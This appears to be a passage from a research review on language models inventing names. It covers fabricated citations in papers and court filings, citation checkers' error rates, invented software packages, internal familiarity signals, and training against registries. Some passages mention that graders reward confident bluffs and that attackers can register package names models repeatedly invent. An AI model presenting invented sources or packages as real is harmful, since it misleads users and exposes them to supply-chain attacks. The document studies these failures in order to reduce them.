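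The increase is steeper in research on language. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined 17,842 papers from three conferences in that field. The number of papers with an invented reference rose from 20 in 2024 (0.28%) to 275 in 2025 (2.59%). At the last conference of 2025, the share was 3.7%. *Testing Our Foundations* found three invented references in papers from the main symposium on computing education in 2025 and 17 in 2026, when 2.3% of papers were affected. These counts are small, but the study used a strict definition.

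Submissions presumably contain fabricated references more often than accepted papers do. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) draws on 647 submissions that the organisers of another machine-learning conference, ICLR 2026, rejected without review because of fabricated references.

People were miscopying references and citing sources nobody else could find long before they used chatbots, so an untraceable reference is not always a model's work. Xu and colleagues found one in a paper at a security conference in the summer of 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. The reference was to a talk at a 2021 symposium, but the symposium's complete proceedings contain no such paper.

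In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate how many references are invented without judging individual ones. They took 111 million references from 2.5 million papers and measured the share whose titles they couldn't match to any known work. That share was fairly steady until late 2022 and then climbed. They treat the old level as ordinary error and only the excess as invention. By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references in bioRxiv (biology preprints), 0.27% in PubMed Central (biomedical journal articles), 0.39% in arXiv, and 1.91% in SSRN (working papers in social science and law). Assuming the trend continued to December, they estimate 146,932 invented references in these four collections in 2025.

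If the databases have always lacked some fraction of genuine papers, subtracting the old level removes those false alarms without anyone having to find them. The estimate would be too high if researchers had started citing more genuine works that the databases lack. Zhao and colleagues have some evidence that language models are responsible, since the excess is larger in the arXiv subfields where abstracts show more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44). However, their check accepts a title if Google Scholar lists several papers citing it, so it can miss an invented reference that enough people have copied. I would trust the rise and the rough size of the estimate, but not the exact figure.

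It is less clear how the inventions are spread across papers. In İlter's audit, two papers accounted for 11 of the 13. Zhao and colleagues instead found most of the growth in papers where only a few references fail to match, and very little in papers where half or more do. Similarly, 92% of the affected papers in the NeurIPS data had just one or two invented references. İlter's sample of 50 papers is too small to settle this, since a handful of careless papers can easily dominate it. If most affected papers contain only one or two invented references, reviewers will find them hard to spot among forty or fifty genuine ones.

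### How often the checkers are wrong

Take İlter's rate and suppose that a journal checks 10,000 references, of which 14 are invented. Its checker catches all 14 and wrongly flags only 2% of the real ones. That still produces about 200 false alarms, so some 93% of its 214 flags are wrong. In general, if a share $\pi$ of references are invented, and the checker flags a share $d$ of the inventions and a share $f$ of the real references, then

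$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}.$$

With $\pi$ at 0.14%, a perfect detector of inventions would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.14% just to be right half the time.

The checkers in published tests are far from that. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested 12 language models without search tools, and a simple program that only checks whether the DOI works, on 2,526 references, some genuine and the others with 14 kinds of planted error. The DOI program had the lowest false-alarm rate, wrongly flagging 4% of the genuine references, but it caught only 22% of the bad ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged 5% and caught 48%, while Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 15% and caught 91%. DeepSeek-V3.2 also caught 91%, but it did so by flagging most references, including 70% of the genuine ones, the highest false-alarm rate in the test.

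Kim and colleagues work out what this would mean at a conference where 2% of references are invented. Only about one in six flags from Gemini 2.5 Pro would be right, even though its flags are the most reliable of the group. The 2% figure is also a high estimate. At İlter's lower rate, only about one in 76 of the same model's flags would be right.

Database searches increased false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged about 13% of real references when working from memory and 43% when it could look them up. The models tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match. Each database has gaps, so checking three in that way gives a real paper three chances to be wrongly flagged. The sensible rule is to flag a reference only when all the databases lack it or when a record contradicts it. Kim and colleagues reduced false alarms to 4% while catching 99% of bad references by running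 their own rule-based program first and sending only the uncertain cases to a language model. However, they developed that program alongside the test and say the result is an upper bound.

False alarms are more common for newer papers. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of the real references in the main test, which mostly date from 2021 to 2023, and 76% of those in a separate set from 2024 and 2025. The model seems to apply the closed-world assumption to its own memory, treating papers it doesn't recognize as nonexistent. Changing only the wording of the prompt could shift a model's false-alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points.

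*CiteAudit* tests checkers on two sets of references, one with errors that the researchers planted and one with errors they found in real manuscripts. In the table, a false alarm is a real reference that the checker called fake, and a miss is a bad reference that it called real.

| Checker | False alarms, planted errors | False alarms, real manuscripts | Misses, planted errors | Misses, real manuscripts |
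|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 48% | 9% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 26% | 1% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14% | 14% | 25% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 17% | 47% | 28% | 28% |
| *CiteAudit*'s own program | 4% | 5% | 3% | 5% |

GPT-5.2 made no false alarms on the 3,586 real references in the first set, but rejected nearly half of the 2,889 real references in the second. Claude Sonnet 4.5's false alarm rate fell sharply between the same two sets. False alarm rates changed completely for three of the five checkers, and those rates determine whether anyone can use such a tool. *CiteAudit* describes the two sets as strongly consistent because GPTZero catches the same share of the bad references in both, which is true of the misses but not of the false alarms. A good score on tidy test data is therefore weak evidence of how a checker will behave on real reference lists. The program that did best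 was built by the same researchers who made the test. "Fake" here also includes real papers with wrong details, so not every miss is an invented paper.

Some of the big audits had much lower false alarm rates than these tests would suggest. The program that Xu and colleagues ran over 2.2 million references flagged only 2,530. Sixteen research assistants spent about a month going through the flags and found that 1,301 were real papers, 490 were websites and other non-academic sources, and 739 were actually wrong. Most flags were therefore false alarms, but these made up less than 0.1% of all the references. The program kept false alarms low by trying several databases, then a web search, then reading the reference again in case it had misread it the first time. Sakai and colleagues used a simpler title match and had to check 2,950 suspicious papers to find 295 with an invented reference. Counting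 the flags in each paper was a useful shortcut, since only 5% of papers with a single flag had an invented reference, compared with 77% of papers with four or more.

We know much less about what these audits missed. Xu and colleagues checked 400 of the references that their program had passed and found nothing wrong. But invented references are so rare in published papers that a sample of 400 would most likely have contained none, even if the program had missed as many as it found. A program that compares only titles will also pass a reference with the right title and invented authors.

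Human checking doesn't look much better. Each of the NeurIPS papers had three to five expert reviewers. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of the invented references submitted to arXiv get past its moderators, who aren't specifically looking for them. When they followed 2,241 biology preprints into journals, 85% of the suspect references were still in the published versions. In a survey by Xu and colleagues, 77% of reviewers said they don't check references thoroughly.

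A checker's flags are more reliable in training than in journal screening, because more of the references are fake. When a model writes references from memory and half of them are fake, as in *GhostCite*, a checker that wrongly flags 2% of real references will be right about 98% of the time when it flags one. The same checker would give a journal editor too many false accusations, but it could provide a usable training signal, at least until the model rarely invents references.

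### Court cases

Only counts, not rates, are available for court filings. Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods in legal documents. It had 116 cases in May 2025, when Willison (2025) wrote about it. By late December it had about 712, roughly 90% of them from 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The legal-technology company Vaquill gives the total on 10 October 2026 as 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States. The database therefore grew by around 80 entries a month in the second half of 2025 and almost twice as many in 2026.

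A case gets into the database only if someone notices the problem and a court writes about it. Judges and opposing lawyers now know to look, so some of the growth must come from better detection. Nobody knows how many filings contain undetected inventions, or how many were prepared with a language model. We therefore can't infer from the count whether a lawyer who asks a chatbot for precedents today is more or less likely to get a fake one than in 2023.

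The entries also cover more than inventions. Charlotin labels each problem by type, separating fabricated case law from real case law that was misrepresented. The entry for one British immigration case from November 2025 lists one fabricated decision and four misrepresented ones. A lookup would have caught only the fabricated one, so the headline total overstates the number of inventions.

### People, and papers that someone else made up

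No comparable audit exists for invented people, because there is no list to check them against, but invented references provide some evidence. Zhao and colleagues tried to match the authors named in suspect references to the profiles of real researchers, and were 22% less likely to succeed than with ordinary references, so some of the authors are invented too. The NeurIPS references include a paper by "John Smith and Jane Doe", and İlter found one by "The AI Guy". More often, the names belong to real people, who get credit for work they never did.

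Researchers can also make up a name themselves and see whether the model treats it as real. Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026), in *MuninAI*, did this with a research assistant that answers questions from a laboratory's own collection of papers. They asked it about 300 papers that don't exist, and it never cited a paper as part of the collection when it wasn't there. The test only checked the DOIs in the answers against the collection, so it doesn't show whether the assistant said other false things about the imaginary papers.

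In a second, harder test, the researchers removed real papers from the collection and repeated questions that the assistant had previously answered correctly from them. The assistant declined to answer about nine times in ten with two of the three underlying models, and about eight times in ten with the third. In the remaining cases it answered without the source paper.

### Whether the rates are falling, and what search changes

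The share of mentioned packages that are invented has stayed roughly flat since 2024 among the best commercial models. It has fallen a great deal among the strongest open models, if DeepSeek V3.2 is typical. Churilov tested the models without search, and notes that an assistant that can look up packages might avoid these errors altogether.

In published work, by contrast, invented references have become more common. Every audit that compares years found more in the later one, and Zhao and colleagues saw no sign of levelling off in their data, which run to August 2025. The rise could come from wider use of models, even if the models themselves improved. If models invented half as many references but four times as many authors used them, the literature would still end up with twice as many fakes. Tests in which researchers ask models for references can't separate these effects either. Experiments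 from 2023 to 2025 found that between 20% and 91% of references were invented, and the results vary so much with the model and question that they obscure any trend.

The evidence that online search reduces invented references is mixed, even though a model that has just opened a paper has no need to guess its title. Xu and colleagues ran their 13 models with and without search and found no consistent effect. They switched on step-by-step reasoning at the same time, so the effect of search alone is unclear, and some models may hardly have used it. *CiteAudit* reports that commercial chatbots don't reliably search even when instructed to. The steepest rise in invented references in published work began in mid-2024. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the spread of AI search and research assistants may be part of the reason, because these tools made it easy to produce a whole reference list without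 reading anything. That is a guess, but it fits the timing better than the release of ChatGPT does.

Tests of complete products find many errors even with search, though the error rates include more than invented sources. In *HalluHard* (2026), Fan, Delsad and colleagues held multi-turn conversations with models about law, research, medicine and code, and required the models to cite sources for factual claims. The best setup, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, still had an error rate of about 30%. Their judging program opens the cited page to check whether it supports the claim, and citations that failed this check stayed common with search switched on. A 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), found error rates of 17% to 33% for legal research tools that search before they answer.

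## Whether invented names have a cause of their own

Inventing a package may be the same mistake as inventing a birthday. If so, registries matter mainly because they make one form of a general mistake easy to count. But some findings seem specific to names. Models have internal signals that track whether a name is familiar, and models from four different companies invent some of the same packages.

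### Why a newly trained model makes errors

Kalai and colleagues base the general account on a comparison between writing a statement and judging whether a statement is valid. They prove that a model that would judge validity badly must also make errors when it writes statements.

Divide the plausible statements on some subject into a valid set $V$ and a set of errors $E$. The test of judgement is half valid statements from the training text and half errors picked at random from $E$. A language model gives every statement a probability, so it can serve as a judge too: count a statement as valid if its probability is above $1/|E|$. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of the test that this judge gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's own output that falls in $E$, then

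$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

The last term, $\delta$, measures calibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cut-off and the frequency of such statements in the training text.

The proof considers the judge's two possible mistakes. If the judge accepts an error, the model gives that error a probability above $1/|E|$ and will sometimes write it. If the judge rejects a valid statement, the model gives a low probability to something that real text contains. A calibrated model can't shift the missing probability to statements above the cut-off, and the valid statements below it can hold at most $|V|/|E|$ in total, so the rest goes to errors. The factor of 2 appears because each kind of statement makes up half the test.

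If a perfectly calibrated model misjudges 20% of the test, and there are 100 plausible errors for every valid statement, at least 39% of what it writes on the subject is false. The theorem assumes error-free training text, so a model can produce false output without having trained on bad text, though bad text can add to it.

Facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, are the clearest case. If the training text has ten statements of birthdays, five about Einstein, two about Marie Curie, and one each about three obscure people, then three of the ten concern someone who appears only once. Alan Turing's estimator takes that share, 30%, as the chance that the next statement from the same source will be about someone who hasn't appeared yet. That person's birthday isn't in the training text and can't be worked out from the others. But a calibrated model gives birthdays about as often as the text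 does, so it makes one up, and the date is wrong 364 times in 365. The number of people who appear once indicates how many others are missing, but those people aren't necessarily the ones the model gets wrong, since it may have memorised their birthdays.

For a large training set, let $\text{sr}$ be the share of the $N$ statements whose subject appears only once, and let $E_c$ be the set of wrong answers to question $c$. With a probability of at least 99%,

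$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta.$$

If 20% of 100 million birthday statements are one-offs and calibration is perfect, the error rate must be at least about 18%. With one million statements the minimum is about 8%, and with ten statements the formula guarantees no minimum. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can get its error rate down to roughly the share of one-offs, so for facts like these the minimum is close to the best such a model can do.

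This part of the theory covers only base models, which have been trained only to predict text. A model can get below the floor on errors by giving up calibration, for instance by answering "I don't know" far more often than people do in its training text. Developers could teach it to do that afterwards, but the usual tests discourage it by scoring an abstention no higher than a wrong answer. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, though its scoring guide may rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains an invention. Several of the ten use a language model to grade answers, so a convincing bluff may get full marks.

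### How well the theorem fits names

The theory was meant to cover invented names from the start. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), an earlier version of the argument, opens with the example of references to articles that don't exist. Kalai and Vempala also expect models to get different types of fact wrong at different rates.

But a request for a package, unlike one for a birthday, may have several good answers. In the version of the theorem that includes prompts, the term $|V|/|E|$ becomes the largest number of valid answers to any prompt divided by the smallest number of plausible errors for any prompt. If one prompt has 20 suitable packages and another has only 60 plausible fakes, that term is a third, and the 39% in the earlier example drops to about 7%. This lowers the minimum rate of invention that the theorem guarantees, but models won't necessarily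 invent fewer packages. A model with no suitable package to suggest can also name a famous one that does part of the job, a fallback that doesn't exist for birthdays.

References fit this explanation less well, since most real papers aren't one-off facts, but the theory of Kalai and colleagues also allows for errors about common facts. Some of these errors happen because the model can't represent the pattern. They give the example of an old type of model that chooses each word based on the previous two. It can't tell whether "completely out of" should lead to "her mind" or "his mind", because the deciding word is too far back. If the two sentences are equally common, it must get at least half of them wrong, however many examples it has read. Other errors happen because the training text contains false statements, which a model may repeat.

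So a model may have read a name many times and still get it wrong. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier studies that models both lack knowledge and fail to retrieve, compare and apply what they know. For names, part of that failure to use knowledge is visible inside the model.

### Signals for familiar names

As a model reads, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, searched these activations for directions (particular combinations of the numbers) that track whether the model knows about the person or thing named. They asked two versions of Google's Gemma 2 for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

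The researchers found one direction that is active mostly on known names and another that is active mostly on unknown ones, across all four types. The first responds to the film *12 Angry Men* and the second to "20 Angry Men". These directions also affect behaviour. The smaller Gemma model normally declined to answer some of 100 questions about unknown names. When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" direction, it declined nearly all of them and also declined to answer about a famous player. Removing that direction from the model's weights sharply reduced refusals. Strengthening the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly, though in one example the model invented facts about a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in a Llama model.

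Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default, but a signal for familiar names suppresses that default. The name "Michael Jordan" activates the signal, while "Michael Batkin" doesn't, so the model declines to answer questions about Batkin. When the researchers artificially switched on the "known answer" signal, the model fairly consistently answered that Batkin plays chess.

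The signal can also misfire without any interference, when the model recognises a name but knows little else about the person. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write, but when asked about a less famous researcher, it replied that it didn't know. The paper it credited to Karpathy is real, so the example shows how a familiar name can lead to a wrong answer, but not how a model invents a title.

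These signals track familiarity, which isn't the same as existence. Ferrando and colleagues took their names from Wikidata, a public database of facts, so most of their "unknown" names presumably belong to real things that the model knew little about. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) directly compared famous, obscure real and made-up names in four Polish models, with 42 names of each kind in each of four categories (athletes, cities, writers and musicians). Before the model began its answer, a simple measure of how its activity was spread across neurons separated famous names from made-up ones almost perfectly. Given one of each at random, it ranked them correctly 95% to 100% of the time. But it separated famous names from obscure real ones just as well, so a model that abstained whenever this signal was weak would refuse to discuss obscure real places as readily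 as invented ones.

The Polish models hardly ever abstained. Brzezinka collected 2,520 answers about athletes, two thirds of them about obscure or made-up ones, and found two refusals and one hedged answer. The signal was near its maximum even in the smallest model, which gave no fully correct answers about the 42 famous athletes. The largest model gave fully correct answers about 19 of them. Recognising a name evidently comes well before knowing much about the person, so there are many opportunities for misfires of the kind Anthropic describes.

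Models also fail to act on a signal they have when no names are involved. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models questions that had no definite answer or lacked the information needed to answer them. Just before each answer, they compared the model's strongest tendency to begin answering with its strongest tendency to begin an "I don't know". The difference predicted fairly well which questions were unanswerable, yet the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable ones. Parts of the model in the earlier layers pushed towards an answer, and later parts pushed back, often too weakly to reverse it. A small program trained on the activity of these parts judged when to answer 12 percentage points more accurately than the models did by default. If models invent names in the same way, the cause may be a general tendency to answer.

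### When the model supplies the name

Ferrando, Brzezinka and Anthropic mostly studied names the user had typed. A model that invents a package has no complete name to recognise until it has written one, and by then it may be halfway through an install command.

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had several models write long answers full of names, dates and citations, and had Claude search the web to label each item as supported or not. They then trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations as it writes, to predict the labels. In a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the best probe ranked an unsupported item above a supported one 90% of the time. A method that samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary did so 71% of the time.

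The probe is much less reliable than a registry lookup. It caught about 70% of the unsupported items when set to wrongly flag 10% of the genuine ones. The labels were also rough. When the researchers planted errors in Wikipedia passages, their labelling system caught 81% of them but wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items. "Unsupported" also covers mistakes such as a wrong date of birth, which isn't an invention.

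More tellingly, the probes detected wrong answers to maths problems almost as well, even though they were trained only on factual text and those answers contain no names to recognise. Obeso and colleagues suggest that the probes may have learned a broader signal of correctness. A probe trained on one model also worked nearly as well on text from another, so at least part of what it detects doesn't depend on the inner state of the model that wrote the text.

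Models can sometimes reject their own inventions when asked directly. In the 2024 package tests, Spracklen and colleagues showed ChatGPT and DeepSeek models package names that the models had invented, and the models identified them as fictitious with about 80% accuracy. This fits the theory of Kalai and colleagues, which distinguishes writing from judging. Their theorem sets a minimum for errors in writing but no maximum, so a model can judge names fairly well and still write many bad ones. The result also suggests that models invent some names that they could have flagged as doubtful.

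### The same names again and again

A random guess would rarely come out the same way twice. DeepSeek's model gave three different wrong dates when asked three times for Kalai's birthday. Invented package names recur much more often. Spracklen and colleagues took prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each one ten more times. About 45% of the invented names came back every time, about 15% came back in only some of the reruns, and about 40% never came back.

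If a name has an even chance of appearing in all ten reruns, it must have about a 93% chance of appearing in each. That looks more like a settled mistake than a guess among many possibilities. How often a model repeats itself also depends on how much randomness its settings allow, and the reruns used identical prompts, so a different wording might have produced a different name. Even so, a check that relies on a model giving inconsistent answers will miss many of these inventions. Because the names recur, an attacker also has a reason to register them.

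Different models also often invent the same names. In Churilov's tests, all five models invented the same 104 package names, 88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript. These are under 5% of the 2,282 different names the models invented, but they account for 42% of all mentions of invented packages. Part of that share is to be expected, because a name that comes up often has more chances to appear in every model's answers. But five models choosing independently among millions of possible names would hardly ever invent the same one.

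Churilov suggests two mechanisms and tests neither. The first is shared training text. Tutorials and forum posts may refer to a package by an informal name, or by the name programmers import, instead of its registry name, and models trained on the same posts would learn the same wrong name. The second is that models apply a naming convention too widely. The JavaScript framework Ember has modules whose names look just like those of npm packages, but they come only as part of Ember's main package. A model that has learned the convention may reasonably but wrongly try to install one of them by itself.

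Of the 104 invented names, 54 are one edit away from a registered package, meaning that adding, removing or changing one character would make them real. They look like half-remembered names, which would be consistent with either mechanism. But PyPI lists about 857,000 names and npm about 4.2 million, so some near misses must be coincidences. When Churilov allowed two edits, 81 of the 104 names were close to a real one, so later versions of the study allow only one.

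Explanations based on naming conventions are also easy to invent after the fact. Spracklen and colleagues attributed JavaScript's higher rate in 2024 to npm's larger and more fragmented collection of names. Python now has the higher rate, and Churilov suggests that its mixture of naming styles gives models more ways to combine words wrongly. Both explanations are plausible, but a correct explanation in 2024 should have given some reason to expect the order to reverse.

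Most invented names aren't shared between models. In the 2024 tests, as Churilov notes, 81% of the distinct invented names came from only one of the 16 models. Even in the newer tests, two models shared on average only about 22% of their combined invented names. There seems to be a small group of shared mistakes, which probably have shared causes, and a much larger number of one-off inventions that look more like the guesses in the general theory.

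### Names that the user supplies

*Importing Phantoms* (2025), a study of invented packages, calls a hallucination "induced" when the user names the non-existent package first and the model uses the name, and "natural" when the model comes up with the name itself.

Dasu and colleagues gave 17 models impossible programming requests, which mainly test the induced kind. In one, the user asks for help with a plausible but non-existent npm package for loading settings, and 16 of the 17 models treated it as real. Ten of the twelve prompts about non-existent npm packages fooled at least 16 models. All 17 models had public weights, so the best commercial models may do better.

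Other requests broke a known rule, for example by asking for an algorithm faster than the proven limit. Larger models were much better at spotting these, but their advantage was far smaller for fictional software. The table gives the share of requests for which the models wrote ungrounded code instead of objecting.

| Size of model | Theoretically impossible tasks | Non-existent software of all kinds | Non-existent npm and Rust packages |
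|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion parameters | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more | 32% | 61% | 85% |

This is roughly what the general theory predicts. An impossible algorithm violates a principle that a model can learn once and apply to many requests. Whether anyone has registered a plausible name is an arbitrary fact, like a birthday, that a model can't derive from a principle. Models did well when the name was visibly wrong, falling for a misspelled version of a real package only 14% of the time, compared with 94% for a correctly spelled but fictional npm package. Yet half of Churilov's shared names are one character away from a real package. Models seem better at noticing a user's misspelling than at avoiding similar errors of their own, although the benchmark may have misspelled more familiar packages.

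Wording also mattered. When the prompt presented the task as writing internal documentation, a routine framing that assumes the package exists, models produced ungrounded code 64% of the time, compared with 43% when the user claimed to be learning the language. Each request came in only one wording, so the tasks themselves may explain part of the gap, but the wordings ranked in the same order after Dasu and colleagues adjusted for the type of task.

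Some models noticed the problem but answered anyway. About 19% of the ungrounded answers included a warning. The share was 29% for the three models that did best overall and 4% for the two oldest. Dasu and colleagues think that models learn to notice a suspect request before they learn to act on it. The unused signals that Brzezinka and Nguyen and colleagues report would fit that order, but the findings come from different models and tests, so they may not show the same thing.

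Going along with a false premise and inventing a name unprompted may still share a cause. The benchmark included 91 ordinary requests that the models could satisfy. Models that made things up more often on these also did worse on the impossible ones (a correlation of 0.64 across the 17 models). Dasu and colleagues take this as a sign of a general tendency to fabricate. The correlation could equally reflect ability, since weak models do worse at most things. And a model could learn to question package names in a prompt without getting better at choosing names itself.

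### Demands for references

The task can also affect whether a gap in knowledge leads to an invented name or to something else. In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) had four AI systems write 36 academic-style documents under different instructions, then checked the references against Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv. Documents written under stricter citation demands had higher rates of invalid or inconsistent references. Unsupported claims were more common when the instructions made no such demands.

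A writer who has to give a source for every sentence and doesn't know one can invent it, cite something irrelevant or leave the sentence out. If sources are optional, the writer can make the claim without one. If models behave similarly, a prompt that asks for fewer references will reduce the inventions, but the model will still lack the knowledge, and its unsourced claims can't be checked against a registry. Thirty-six documents are too few to put much weight on, and "invalid or inconsistent" includes real papers with wrong details. But the result counts against treating invented references as a separate fault with its own cause.

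### How far the two accounts agree

The evidence about names doesn't contradict the theory of Kalai and colleagues. The theory sets a minimum for errors, and its other sources of error, poor models and bad text, can account for both of Churilov's mechanisms. A wrong name copied from tutorials comes from bad text, while an over-extended convention comes from a model that has learned the wrong pattern. But a theory that can account for so many kinds of error is hard to refute. It also doesn't predict which names models will invent or why five models would choose the same one, so we need facts about the names themselves to explain those.

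The difference would affect which remedy works. Scoring that makes a model abstain unless it is 90% confident should remove many one-off guesses. It might not remove a name that the model gives in nearly every run, if the model is as sure of the name as that consistency implies. But the models that could recognise four fifths of their own inventions were evidently less sure of those names than their install commands suggested, so better scoring might remove some of the repeated names too. The hardest case is a name that a model has learned from dozens of mistaken tutorials, because nothing in its training gives it a reason to doubt the name. A registry would supply the information that the model lacks in that case.

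Training against a registry could therefore teach a model that certain names are wrong, or it could teach the model to act on its own signs of doubt. The first would help with those names and perhaps with similar ones, but it probably wouldn't carry over to claims that no registry covers. The second might, because the results of Nguyen and colleagues and of Obeso and colleagues suggest that those signs extend well beyond names.

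## Training a model against a registry

Few public experiments have trained a model against a registry, and they used small models, the largest with 16 billion parameters. Two groups have used PyPI to change which package names a model writes, and a student project has used bibliographic databases to reward real references.

### Suppressing invented package names

Spracklen and colleagues call their method Adaptive Unlearning. "Unlearning" usually means making a model forget particular training data, such as someone's private details, without retraining it from scratch. Most unlearning methods start from a list of what to forget. Nobody can list every package name a model might invent, so this method has to find the names during training.

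In each round, the model writes code for a prompt. A program collects package names from the code and from the model's answers to two follow-up questions, as in Spracklen's earlier tests, and looks them up in a saved copy of PyPI's index. It then marks every token as part of a real package name, part of an invented one, or other text.

Training reduces the sum of three terms, one for each kind of token:

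$$L = L_{\text{real}} + 1.25\,L_{\text{invented}} + L_{\text{other}}$$

$L_{\text{real}}$ falls as the model gives more probability to the real names it has just written. $L_{\text{other}}$ does the same for the surrounding text, which keeps the model close to its usual way of writing. $L_{\text{invented}}$ falls as invented names become less likely. If $r$ is the probability that the model now gives an invented name, divided by the probability that the original model gave it, this term works out as

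$$L_{\text{invented}} = \log(1 + r^{\beta}),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the suppression. As a name becomes rarer, the pressure on it fades. With $\beta = 1$, a name at a tenth of its original probability gets less than a fifth of the initial pressure. An older method called gradient ascent pushes against unwanted text without ever easing off, which can damage neighbouring abilities until the model writes gibberish.

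The term for other text was essential. Spracklen and colleagues first left those tokens out of the training, and the model became much worse at coding. It also repeated itself and sometimes kept writing without stopping.

Two other training choices greatly reduced the share of invented packages. First, the model trains several times on each batch of saved answers before writing new ones. With one pass per batch, 13.8% of the packages it named were still invented, compared with 4.0% with 14 passes. Second, once a prompt stops producing invented names or has been used for five rounds, the model rewords it but keeps the same task and required packages. Without rewording, the rate stayed at 10.7% (12.7% in another passage of the paper). With six rewordings per prompt it fell to 3.9%, but with ten it was 6.3%.

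Spracklen and colleagues tried the method on two of DeepSeek's coding models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 16 billion, of which only about 2.4 billion are used for any given token. In the table, the coding score is the average percentage of problems solved at the first attempt on four standard tests.

| Training | Invented packages, 7B | Coding score, 7B | Invented packages, 16B | Coding score, 16B |
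|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.23% | 66.98 | 27.75% | 77.40 |
| Gradient ascent | 7.20% | 66.95 | 13.75% | 77.35 |
| Reinforcing real names only | 12.06% | 68.12 | 24.08% | 63.95 |
| Suppressing invented names only | 12.42% | 68.70 | 7.11% | 61.97 |
| Adaptive Unlearning | 2.56% | 68.57 | 6.13% | 73.17 |

After training, the smaller model invented 88% fewer packages and coded slightly better. The larger one invented 78% fewer, but its coding score fell by 4.2 points. Nearly half of that loss came from HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, where its score fell from 81.1 to 73.2. Spracklen and colleagues suspect that training works less well on a model that uses only some of its parameters at a time, though they didn't test this.

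Gradient ascent halved the larger model's invented names and barely changed its coding score, a better result than the method's reputation suggests. A developer who cared more about coding than about the remaining invented names might reasonably choose it.

### How far the result reaches

The training used 20 prompts, chosen because the untrained model answered each with at least one real package and at least one invented one. For the test, ChatGPT reworded each prompt twice, which gave 40 test prompts. The test therefore used new wording for the same tasks, and the model had already trained on its own rewordings of them. The results show that the suppression survives a change of wording, but not whether it extends to new tasks.

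The rate of invention is also a share of the packages named, so a model could lower it by naming fewer packages, or by naming the same few famous ones everywhere. In one example, two invented web packages became rarer during training, while two real ones, uvicorn and wsgiref, became almost certain to appear. This is the intended effect, but the example covers only one prompt. The coding tests can't show whether the model lowered its rate in either of these ways, because most of them involve short functions that need no outside package.

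Spracklen and colleagues call the suppression "surgical". To support this, they measured how far the model's output probabilities had moved from the original model's, using KL divergence, which is zero when nothing has changed. For the 7B model, it was 0.08 on code, 0.99 on general instructions and 1.42 on questions about packages. They emphasise the ratio of about 18 to 1 between packages and code, but the divergence on general instructions was about 70% of that on packages. The paper doesn't test how well the model follows instructions, so nobody knows whether the change made its general answers worse.

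The comparison with other methods also slightly favours Adaptive Unlearning. On the 7B model, its learning rate (the size of each change to the weights) was five times that of gradient ascent. For runs that hit their time limit, the paper reports the checkpoint (saved version of the model) with the best results. These choices may explain some of the advantage, but the drop from 21% to under 3% is too large for them to explain fully, at least on the tasks that the model trained on.

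### Editing a few of the weights

Adaptive Unlearning changes every weight in the model. *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents BOUND, a method designed to change as few weights as possible. BOUND comes from research on model editing, which alters particular facts or behaviors in a trained model. (This is a different group from the one behind PackMonitor.)

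Most editing methods replace one fact with another, such as the name of a country's president. This doesn't suit package names well, because a request may have many good answers, and a model often mixes real and invented names in the same list. BOUND therefore tries to make the model better at separating real names from invented ones. Using 50 prompts that regularly produce invented names, it compares the model's preference for the opening tokens of invented names with its preference for those of real ones. It then calculates which of the model's weight matrices, the large tables of numbers that make up its layers, affect that comparison most.

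The top five matrices each get a small set of extra numbers, and only those numbers change during training. As in Adaptive Unlearning, one loss term reinforces real names, another suppresses invented ones, and a third discourages other changes. The edit takes under two minutes and produces a file of about 731 kilobytes.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues edited three models with between 6.7 and 8 billion parameters, then tested them on hundreds of other prompts that had also regularly led to invented packages. The average share of recommended packages that were invented fell from 44% to 15%. The test prompts describe different tasks from the ones used for editing, so the result is better evidence of generalisation than a test on reworded prompts would be.

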